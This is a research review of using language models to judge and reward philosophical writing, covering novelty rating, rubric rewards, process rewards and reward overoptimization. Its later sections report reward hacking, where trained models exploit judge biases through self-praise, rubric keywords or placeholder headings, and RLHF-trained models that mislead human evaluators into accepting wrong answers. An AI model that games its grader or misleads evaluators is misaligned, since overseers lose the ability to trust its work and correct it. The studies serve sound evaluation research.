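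People can also recognize a new idea and still not want it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated hypotheses as less novel when they resembled their own, but were more willing to adopt them. How likely a hypothesis was to be true affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as how novel it was. This preference may be reasonable for someone choosing what to spend three years on, but in grading it would favour safe essays.

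Peer reviewers seem to have a similar tendency. In a 2016 experiment with medical research proposals, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel ones. In a famous case, three economics journals rejected George Akerlof's paper on the market for used cars before a fourth published it in 1970, and it later helped him win a Nobel prize. But such cases can't show how often reviewers are wrong, because people rarely remember the strange papers that deserved rejection.

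### Telling Dennett from a language model

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether people could tell a philosopher's answers from a machine's. They further trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without picking the best ones. Participants had to find Dennett's answer among the five.

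The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. The experts would get the same result if they recognized Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessed otherwise. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people without that background were close to chance.

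The experiment shows that a model weak by today's standards could imitate Dennett well enough to fool specialists in short answers of 37 to 146 words. It is poor evidence about insight, because nobody had to say which answer was best. An expert could pick out Dennett's answer from superficial clues in the wording. If she mistook the model's answer for his, the model may have repeated something Dennett had said many times, which might be insightful but wouldn't be the model's insight. The task could even penalize originality, because the experts would have had less reason to attribute an answer to Dennett if it contained a thought he had never published. The researchers could have tested for insight by having experts rate how much each answer added to the debate, without asking who wrote it.

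### How well models rate novelty

Researchers have mostly tested model judges on scientific ideas, so the results apply to philosophy only by analogy. Schopf and Färber turned 1,381 ICLR papers into short summaries and asked models to rate 277 of them on a five-level scale from "not novel" to "highly innovative". The models also saw the titles and abstracts of related work. The main measure, F1, combines the share of papers at a given level that the judge finds with how often it is right when it chooses that level. The table shows the average F1 over the five levels, multiplied by 100. The last two rows are calculations from the mix of papers in the test set.

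| Judge | F1, higher is better | Average error in levels, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Choosing a level at random | about 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always choosing the middle level | 9.6 | 0.86 |

GPT-5 did slightly worse than random choice on one measure and slightly worse than a constant answer on the other. It never correctly identified a paper at the lowest or highest level. Yet its explanations included 86% to 90% of the points that the human reviewers made. This is partly because it made many points, but it also seems to have picked out relevant points but misjudged their importance. An instructor therefore shouldn't assume that a model judge's mark is sensible because its comment is.

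Newer models do better when the differences are large. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used papers that reviewers had clearly praised or criticized for originality. Six models labelled each idea as novel or not, and their F1 scores ranged from 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81 for Claude Opus 4.6. The novel papers were also among the best-rated at the conference and the others among the worst, so a model could have scored well by recognizing good work in general.

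The judges were also very sensitive to the instructions. In one test, they had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a top paper and one from a language model. In some prompts, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judges that conference reviewers had found only one of the ideas novel, without saying which. When the researchers removed this sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 53 percentage points, and it changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs. A department that asks a model about originality could get very different answers depending on how it phrases the question.

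Three model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. When asked to pick the more novel of two hypotheses, a model that could search the web was right 43% of the time. It did worse than chance partly because it gave many hypotheses nearly the same mark.

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, cite a more favourable comparison from another project. A model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.42, while two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.41. If reviewers agree this little, a model can agree with them as much as they agree with each other without being good at the task.

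Comparisons between published research questions and ones written by GPT-5.5 show that models can also be wrong in a consistent direction. One expert preferred the published question in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52% and called many of the rest ties. Chance-corrected agreement between either expert and either model was at most 0.06. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and tied to the papers it had read. A philosophy student could probably impress such a model by writing that "the literature has overlooked" a topic, even if the topic was unimportant.

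### Philosophy papers written and graded by models

*AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"; Takeshita and Matsuda, 2026) describes a system that writes commentaries on a philosophy paper. It proposes five ideas, chooses one, plans the paragraphs, writes an outline and then drafts 3,000 to 4,000 words. At each stage, the model criticizes its own work and revises it once. Generating a commentary costs about one dollar with GPT-5.2.

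Takeshita and Matsuda had the system respond to one of their own articles, about what to do with misleading thought experiments, five times with each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 then graded the papers using a philosophy rubric, and the ones it had written itself averaged more than 85 out of 100. Takeshita and Matsuda found the summaries of their article hard to distinguish from a human researcher's, and thought the criticisms identified real weaknesses but sometimes lacked depth.

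The scores are weak evidence that the papers are good. The judge marked no papers by humans and no deliberately bad ones, so it might have given 85 to almost any tidy paper. GPT-5 also ranked GPT-5.2's papers highest, but the two models come from the same developer and may have similar preferences. The published point values for the five categories add up to 105 instead of the intended 100. The rubric also awards originality and understanding 35 points together, so a paper could earn most of those points by explaining the article well.

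There is also reason to doubt that the system's ideas are original. In all five runs, GPT-5.2 criticized the article's reasoning, and the five criticisms were similar. The judge couldn't detect this because it marked each paper separately. GPT-5 mini produced more varied ideas but got the lowest marks. Philosophers who read many machine-written papers may see the same pattern. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one of them writes that such papers often contain an interesting idea, but about half seem to make the same claim, that AI can't be a knower or give testimony. An instructor who uses a model judge could have it compare each essay's main idea with those of the rest of the class.

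Human judges are now assessing machine-written philosophy in a contest organized by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore, as Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* reports. The *AI Philosophy Competition* allowed each entrant to submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Their verdicts will be much better evidence than a model's marks, but the judges will know that every essay is mostly AI-generated. Mixing in essays by philosophers, without telling the judges which were which, would show whether they apply the same standard to both.

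### Must a judge trained on past writing undervalue new ideas?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people have already written, but this need not make them mark new ideas too low, because they can also learn that reviewers praise surprising ideas. The judges that preferred GPT-5.5's research questions overrated novelty where experts saw little. In Schopf and Färber's test, GPT-5 failed to identify the least novel papers as well as the most novel ones, which looks more like a tendency to avoid extreme marks than a bias against new ideas. Either would give the best essays lower marks than they deserve.

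Training on past judgements can even help. Bao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the scientists' ratings, and it then picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. For comparison, conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two submissions was better, though that is a different task.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A judge learns which kinds of novelty graders have rewarded before, so it may miss an idea that changes what counts as good work. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper giving two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. The paper surveyed almost no literature and answered no objections, so it would lose marks on many rubrics, but it changed the study of knowledge. Researchers could test the argument by training a model only on texts from before a certain year and having it rank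 the papers that philosophy journals published over the next decade. The argument would gain support if the model ranked the papers that later became important no higher than forgotten ones, while reviewers at the time had seen their value.

Letting a model search the literature instead of relying on its memory has helped little so far. Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts of related work per idea, which improved some judges' accuracy and left others' unchanged or slightly worse. A stronger system with unlimited web searches still scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, at ten times the cost. In one case, a judge correctly called an idea novel, but after seeing separate papers on its two components, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

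A judge might also have missed the originality of Gettier's paper, because Bertrand Russell had already described a similar case, in which a man gets the right time from a stopped clock. A search could have found Russell's example, but the judge would still have had to see that Gettier used such cases to refute a definition. Searching is also harder in philosophy than in machine learning because, as Takeshita and Matsuda point out, fewer papers are freely available and their abstracts and structure are less standardized.

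Another reply is that human graders also judge by what they know. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred ideas like their own, so it would be unfair to reject model judges for a fault that people share. But people know different things. Suppose each of five instructors has an independent 20% chance of seeing the value of an unusual idea. The chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If five departments use the same model and it misses the idea in one, it will probably miss it in all five. The advantage of having several human readers can be lost, however, if their marks are averaged. If four of the five instructors give the essay a 6 and one gives it a 10, the average is 6.8, and the student may never learn that one reader thought it was the best essay in the class.

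## Turning argumentative virtues into rewards for training

Averaging also loses information when developers train a model to write, because training requires a single number for each essay. Developers might want that number to reflect argumentative virtues, such as charity (stating an opposing view in its strongest reasonable form before criticizing it) and anticipating objections. The usual method is a rubric reward with a criterion for each virtue.

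### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divide by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a model writes four essays arguing that nobody has a duty to vote. The weights and the judge's decisions are invented.

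| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the case for a duty to vote fairly | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Raises the strongest objection | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a reply that meets that objection | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is only as confident as the argument allows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Essay A, for example, gets (3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.7. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, which is also 0.7. It makes essays like C more likely and essays like D less likely, but it learns nothing from A and B. The confidence criterion has no effect, because all four essays meet it. Essay D loses six points for one omission, because an essay that doesn't raise an objection also fails the criterion for answering one.

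A and B get the same reward, although A has no good reply and B misrepresents the other side. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticize weighted sums for this, and for fixing in advance how much each criterion counts. They instead use a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the whole pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence of an answer's quality and gives more influence to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones.

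Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10. This is close to holistic scoring, and it gave the best results overall.

### What rubric rewards have achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for each question, usually working from a reference answer. In one experiment, they trained the Qwen model on about 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others using criteria written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% when trained with the rubrics, 31.7% when the judge instead compared each training answer with a reference answer, and 23.9% when the judge had no rubric during training.

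The test itself used rubrics, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy checklists. But rubric training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms over training with a rubric-free judge.

Two other results are less encouraging for philosophy. Rubrics that the OpenAI models wrote without a reference answer brought the score to only 32.0%, and philosophy essays have no reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, also did worse than rubrics written for each question, and Harrell's criteria are general too. A developer who wanted to train a model to write about the duty to vote might need a rubric for that question, with criteria such as mentioning how rarely a single vote changes the result.

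In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a large Qwen model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 chatbot requests from users. It then scored pairs of answers against the checklists, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer the better answer in each pair. The smaller model improved on all five tests of instruction-following and general helpfulness. In early runs it sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to address the request directly.

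Several projects have since built on this work. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test and gives extra training on the weakest abilities. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which answers met more criteria while becoming a third shorter, so padding can't explain the gain. The paper uses the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model and to report its score, so the true gain is probably a little smaller than reported.

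| Work | Tested on | Comparison | With rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medical questions | 23.9% with a rubric-free judge | 35.9% |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* | Requests with detailed instructions | 78.1 before training, 76.1 with the same judge but no checklist | 84.1 |
| *Autorubric* | Complex instructions | 0.756 before training | 0.795 |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Mostly medicine and science | Standard GRPO | 1.7 points higher |
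| *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* | Science questions | Before training | Up to 7.43 points higher |

Rubric training can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview got better at several open-ended tasks but worse at following instructions. Training that combined rubrics with program-checked requirements improved the same base model on every test. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a similar finding that combining rubric rewards with checkable rewards worked better than using either alone.

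None of these tests used philosophy essays. The closest may be *Writer-R1* (2026), which applies rubric rewards to open-ended writing. Its judge awards points for each rubric item, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points possible.

### Three things called process

All of these rewards are for a finished answer. A developer could also reward the process, which can mean the steps in the essay's argument, the successive drafts, or the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Any reader can inspect the steps in the argument, but readers usually don't see the model's reasoning.

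Good reasoning, improvement between drafts and a sound final argument don't always occur together. A model may think of a strong objection to its view of voting while reasoning, leave it out of the first draft, and add it to the second with a poor reply. The reasoning that produced the objection was good and the second draft was better than the first, but the final argument still has a bad step. A reward for improvement between drafts would also favour a model that starts with a bad draft.

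*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward for a model's reasoning, in which a judge looks for the kinds of error listed in a rubric. On mathematics problems, models trained with this reward did better than models rewarded for correct answers, and the method worked best with a penalty for very short reasoning.

### Why steps are easier to check in mathematics

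Researchers first developed process rewards for mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared rewards for correct final answers with feedback on each step of grade-school arithmetic problems. The two methods led to similar numbers of correct answers. But about 12% of the correct solutions from models trained directly on final answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with about 4% for the best model trained on step-by-step feedback. A learned reward model did about as well as step-by-step feedback even when its training labels came only from final answers, apparently because it had learned to recognize bad steps.

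Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each new problem. The solution picked was correct 78% of the time. On recent mathematics and science exams, it was correct 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

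Human labels are expensive, so later projects found substitutes. One method has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the final answer is right. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

Neither substitute works for most steps in a philosophy essay, because the essay has no final answer to check and usually depends on premises that Lean can't assess. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Philosophers could not apply this instruction to the premise that wronging people means making their lives go worse, because they disagree about whether the premise is true and which conclusion is right.

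The method for combining step scores doesn't carry over to philosophical essays either. Lightman and colleagues scored a math solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If ten steps each have a probability of 0.98, the solution scores 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, which makes sense for a proof because one error invalidates it. But an essay with three independent arguments against a duty to vote may still succeed when one of them fails, and may even be better for admitting the failure.

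*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that process rewards depend on a meaningful division into steps. In an essay, though, one sentence may state a premise, define a term and answer an objection. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes process rewards as effective in mathematics and coding but hard to extend to open-ended subjects.

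According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, process rewards, which score the steps of the reasoning, give more detailed feedback than rewards for final answers but are easier to exploit when badly specified. If no program can check the steps, the developer needs a model to judge them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that such a judge brings back the weaknesses that checkable rewards were meant to remove.

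### Measuring charity

A developer has to decide how to measure charity before rewarding it. One option is to show an essay's account of the opposing view to people who hold that view, and ask whether they would accept it as a strong statement of their position. Daniel Dennett recommended a similar standard, that writers should state an opposing view so well that its holders wish they had put it that way themselves.

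Defenders of a view disagree with one another, and some reject every summary of it, so the rate at which they accept the model's summaries needs a baseline. The developer could mix in summaries that other defenders wrote. If people who believe in a duty to vote accept 80% of those and 75% of the model's, the model is doing well. If they accept only 30% of the model's, its summaries probably aren't charitable.

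This measure requires defenders to check many statements. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers per question. At that rate, one pass through 3,500 questions would produce 56,000 statements to check, so in practice a model judge would have to predict the defenders' verdicts. Defenders may also approve of a statement because it flatters them, even though a fair statement would show that their view depends on a doubtful premise.

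It takes less work to compare the essay's account with a standard reconstruction of the opposing argument. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can produce such reconstructions. The study used arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model wrote out the premises and conclusion of each argument, and experts removed the bad reconstructions. Other models then had to recover the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion.

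The researchers scored the answers with F1, applied here to the claims that a model lists. Suppose the reference has three premises and a model lists six, including those three. It has found everything, but only half of its list matches, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The twelve models scored only 0.39 to 0.51, but Kierans and colleagues suspected that the test measured format more than reasoning. When they told models how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.67. Removing the source passage barely lowered scores, apparently because the models already knew these arguments. The judge also scored some answers too low. If the reference said that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong, a model that listed these as two separate conclusions could score zero.

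All five models in these experiments scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when each used its best format. That comparison is too generous because the researchers picked each format after seeing the results. When all the models received the same improved instructions, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09. Format therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of the low scores. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to say what a good result would be. The judge's agreement with a human rater was only moderate (kappa = 0.52).

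Using this measure to reward charity would also penalize some improvements to the standard version of an argument. For example, a charitable writer may replace a premise that has a known counterexample. The improved version would match the reference less well and get a lower reward. The comparison is more useful for detecting that an important premise is missing than for detecting that the argument has been strengthened.

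### Measuring the anticipation of objections

A judge can easily check whether an essay contains an objection, but the criterion in the voting example requires the strongest one. To test whether an essay meets it, the developer could give an independent critic (a philosopher or another model) only the essay's thesis and main argument and ask for the best objection. An expert or a model judge would then rate the critic's objection and the essay's own without knowing which is which.

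If the essay's objection scores 0.4 on a scale like LMCA's and the critic's scores 0.7, the essay has missed a stronger objection and falls short by 0.3. If five critics all fail to beat 0.4, the essay's objection is probably the best one, or at least hard to improve on. A fine-tuned judge like the one trained on LMCA's expert ratings could assign these scores cheaply.

The result depends on how well the critics find objections. A weak critic makes every essay look thorough, and a critic trained on the same texts as the writer may overlook the same objection. The measure also favours safe claims, which face no strong objections, unless the developer sets the thesis. The essay's reply needs a separate mark, since a student can raise a strong objection without answering it well.

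### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) uses criteria written for individual cases on a large scale, but to test models rather than train them. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. The criteria cover whether a model identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, reasons clearly, and gives helpful and harmless advice. Their weights run from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful.

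The developers checked whether the criteria favour one side. For each of 30 dilemmas, different experts wrote good reasoning for opposite conclusions. The average scores for the two sides were 0.53 and 0.55, which is reassuring, although a test with so few cases could have missed a bias of several points. Two experts also agreed well on whether an answer met a given criterion (kappa = 0.75), but this doesn't show that they would have agreed on which criteria belong in the rubric.

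The reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before answering satisfied, on average, 81% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 48% of those for weighing considerations. The models' reasoning scores had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Good reasoning also didn't guarantee a good answer. The scores for reasoning and for final answers correlated at only 0.21, or 0.47 after a correction for length.

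Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that some of the criteria were unfairly specific. The instructions had told experts to include only what most good answers would contain. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reword the 44% of criteria that broke this rule, and the average score for final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The higher scores may not be more accurate. Two small models each met more than 87% of the reworded positive criteria, so the new wording may have made them too easy. Criteria that easy would have little effect as rewards, just as the confidence criterion had no effect on the four voting essays. Zhu and Lazar say that the rubrics can't test for fallacies or for whether the recommendation fits the rest of the argument. A model could therefore mention every consideration on the list and still reason badly.

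### Do the virtues produce good philosophy?

Students who state opposing views fairly and anticipate objections tend to write good philosophy papers, but their understanding of the debate may produce both these virtues and the good papers. A model rewarded for the virtues might learn to write convincing paragraphs about objections without getting any better at philosophy.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), researchers rewarded models for moral reasoning itself. A judge marked the models' reasoning as they played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. The researchers had not compared the judge's marks with people's.

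In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested the doubt more directly by rewarding good arguments and checking whether moral judgment improved. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in a dilemma. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments at a time for each dilemma. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and those that won more comparisons got higher rewards. The rewards depended most on dialectical quality, which includes how well an argument deals with counter-arguments.

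The judge was reasonably good at the start. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first for two thirds of the pairs, and it agreed with people on 78.5% of those. The table shows how the model's performance changed on tests it had not trained on.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
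| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. Its arguments also used "must" and "should" much more, and "because", "though" and "even if" less. In a philosophy essay, that could mean fewer reasons and fewer concessions to the other side, although counting words is a crude way to measure either.

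The researchers tested only one small model, which judged its own work, and they ran each version of the training once. No people rated the arguments the model wrote after training, and picking the moral of a fable is very different from writing a philosophy essay. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can agree fairly well with people about arguments and yet be a poor guide for training.

A defender of these rewards can say that the virtues are part of good philosophy, not just signs of it. If people who believe in a duty to vote accept an essay's account of their view, and capable critics can't find a stronger objection than the one it answers, the essay has done two things a philosopher should do, whether a person or a model wrote it. Results in mathematics also suggest that rewarding good steps can produce better steps when the feedback is accurate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues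 rewarded a general impression of quality, with no independent critics or defenders of the views discussed to check it.

This reply is convincing for demanding measures but much less so for a criterion such as "discusses an objection", which a model can meet without thinking hard. But demanding measures are also expensive, so in training a model judge would have to replace the defenders and critics. Even if an essay passes both tests, its thesis may be dull, or the writer may have kept the thesis when the objection should have changed their mind.

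An experiment could show how much the virtues help. A developer would train two copies of a model using the same judge, rewarding the first for charity and anticipating objections and the second for its overall mark. Both copies would write essays on new questions, and philosophers who didn't know which copy wrote each essay would judge something that neither reward measured directly, such as whether the essay taught them anything about the problem. If the first copy was more charitable but its essays taught them no more than the second's, that would justify the doubt about whether rewarding these virtues helps.

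## What happens when writing is optimized against a grader

A student might ask a chatbot for 100 essays on the duty to vote and hand in the one that a model judge marks highest. Training with a rubric reward repeats this kind of selection many times. Both methods optimize writing against a grader, and both can produce sophistry, which is writing that earns a better mark without a better argument, such as an essay that gets 9 out of 10 for an argument worth 6. Selection alone can cause this, even if nobody intends it.

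### Picking the best of many essays

A judge's mark is the essay's quality plus an error. Suppose essay A deserves 6 and gets 5, while essay B deserves 5 and gets 7. The judge prefers B, the worse essay, because the error is +2 for B and −1 for A. Picking the essay with the highest mark therefore selects for both quality and errors in the essay's favor.

The luck matters more when there are more essays to choose from. Suppose a model's essays deserve 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to quality. This judge has a reliability of 0.5 and picks the better of two essays 75% of the time. The table shows the average result of picking the essay with the highest mark.

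| Essays to choose from | Mark of the chosen essay | Mark it deserves | Mark it deserves if 1 essay in 100 fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 3.0 |

In the third column, picking from more essays keeps improving the chosen essay, but its quality rises only half as fast as its mark. The gap between them grows from 0.4 points to 2.3, so the mark becomes increasingly misleading.

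The last column adds a rare kind of essay that deserves only 3 but always gets the highest mark, perhaps because it mentions every item in the rubric. Such an essay turns up in 2% of pairs, 63% of sets of 100 and almost every set of 1,000. As the sets get larger, the quality of the chosen essay therefore rises at first and then falls below that of an essay picked at random. A department that tested this judge on 50 essays picked at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing no essay of this kind.

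### The first overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) instead. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

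The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Overoptimization is training, or selecting, past that peak. For picking the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

R is the improvement over a random answer, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the improvement is greatest at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the answer is no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is similar, with log d in place of the last d.

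Independent errors like those in the third column of the table can't produce a falling curve. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the fall was a different kind of error, in which a pattern that held for ordinary answers broke down for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a reward model trained only on answers in that range will keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond it.

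These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the large reward model was only a substitute for human opinion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how the limit depends on the amount of data. They found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and K measures how far training has moved the writer from its starting point. Once K passes log M, more training brings little improvement and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes this limit hard to raise. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but increases the achievable improvement by only 41%. A developer with few ratings from philosophers would have to stop training early, and would need many more ratings to improve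 the writer much further.

### When the target is a rubric

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, which might make it harder to exploit than a general impression of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. One judge marked the answers during training, and three stronger models not used in the training marked them again with the same rubrics.

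When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the marks it gave rose sharply, while the outside judges' marks soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit at each stage. In medicine, all three outside judges rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the share to between 15% and 28% and stopped it from growing. But the rubric itself was still a problem. The outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without a rubric. On seven-point scales, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The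 rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something and less than 9% to avoiding faults.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), using questions from outside the training set. In medicine, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose, although the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the writing changed.

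In both projects the weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, so the steepest declines would probably be less steep with a good judge today. The results for incomplete rubrics are more worrying, because they also appeared with the stronger judge.

Some features are easier to exploit than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in a judge by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell, starting between training steps 68 and 478. This never happened in the other two settings, perhaps because the model rarely produced the feature by chance. In medicine, the model that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on a separate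 test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

Models began exploiting the bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On one set of tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. If the same holds for philosophy, phrases such as "one might object" would be among the first things a model overuses, because good essays often contain them.

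### Training on human approval

A model can also learn to exploit human graders. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward meant to imitate human approval, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues used two rewards for this task. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could write their own tests. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell when people were wrong.

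| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

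The share of correct answers barely improved. In the second row, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

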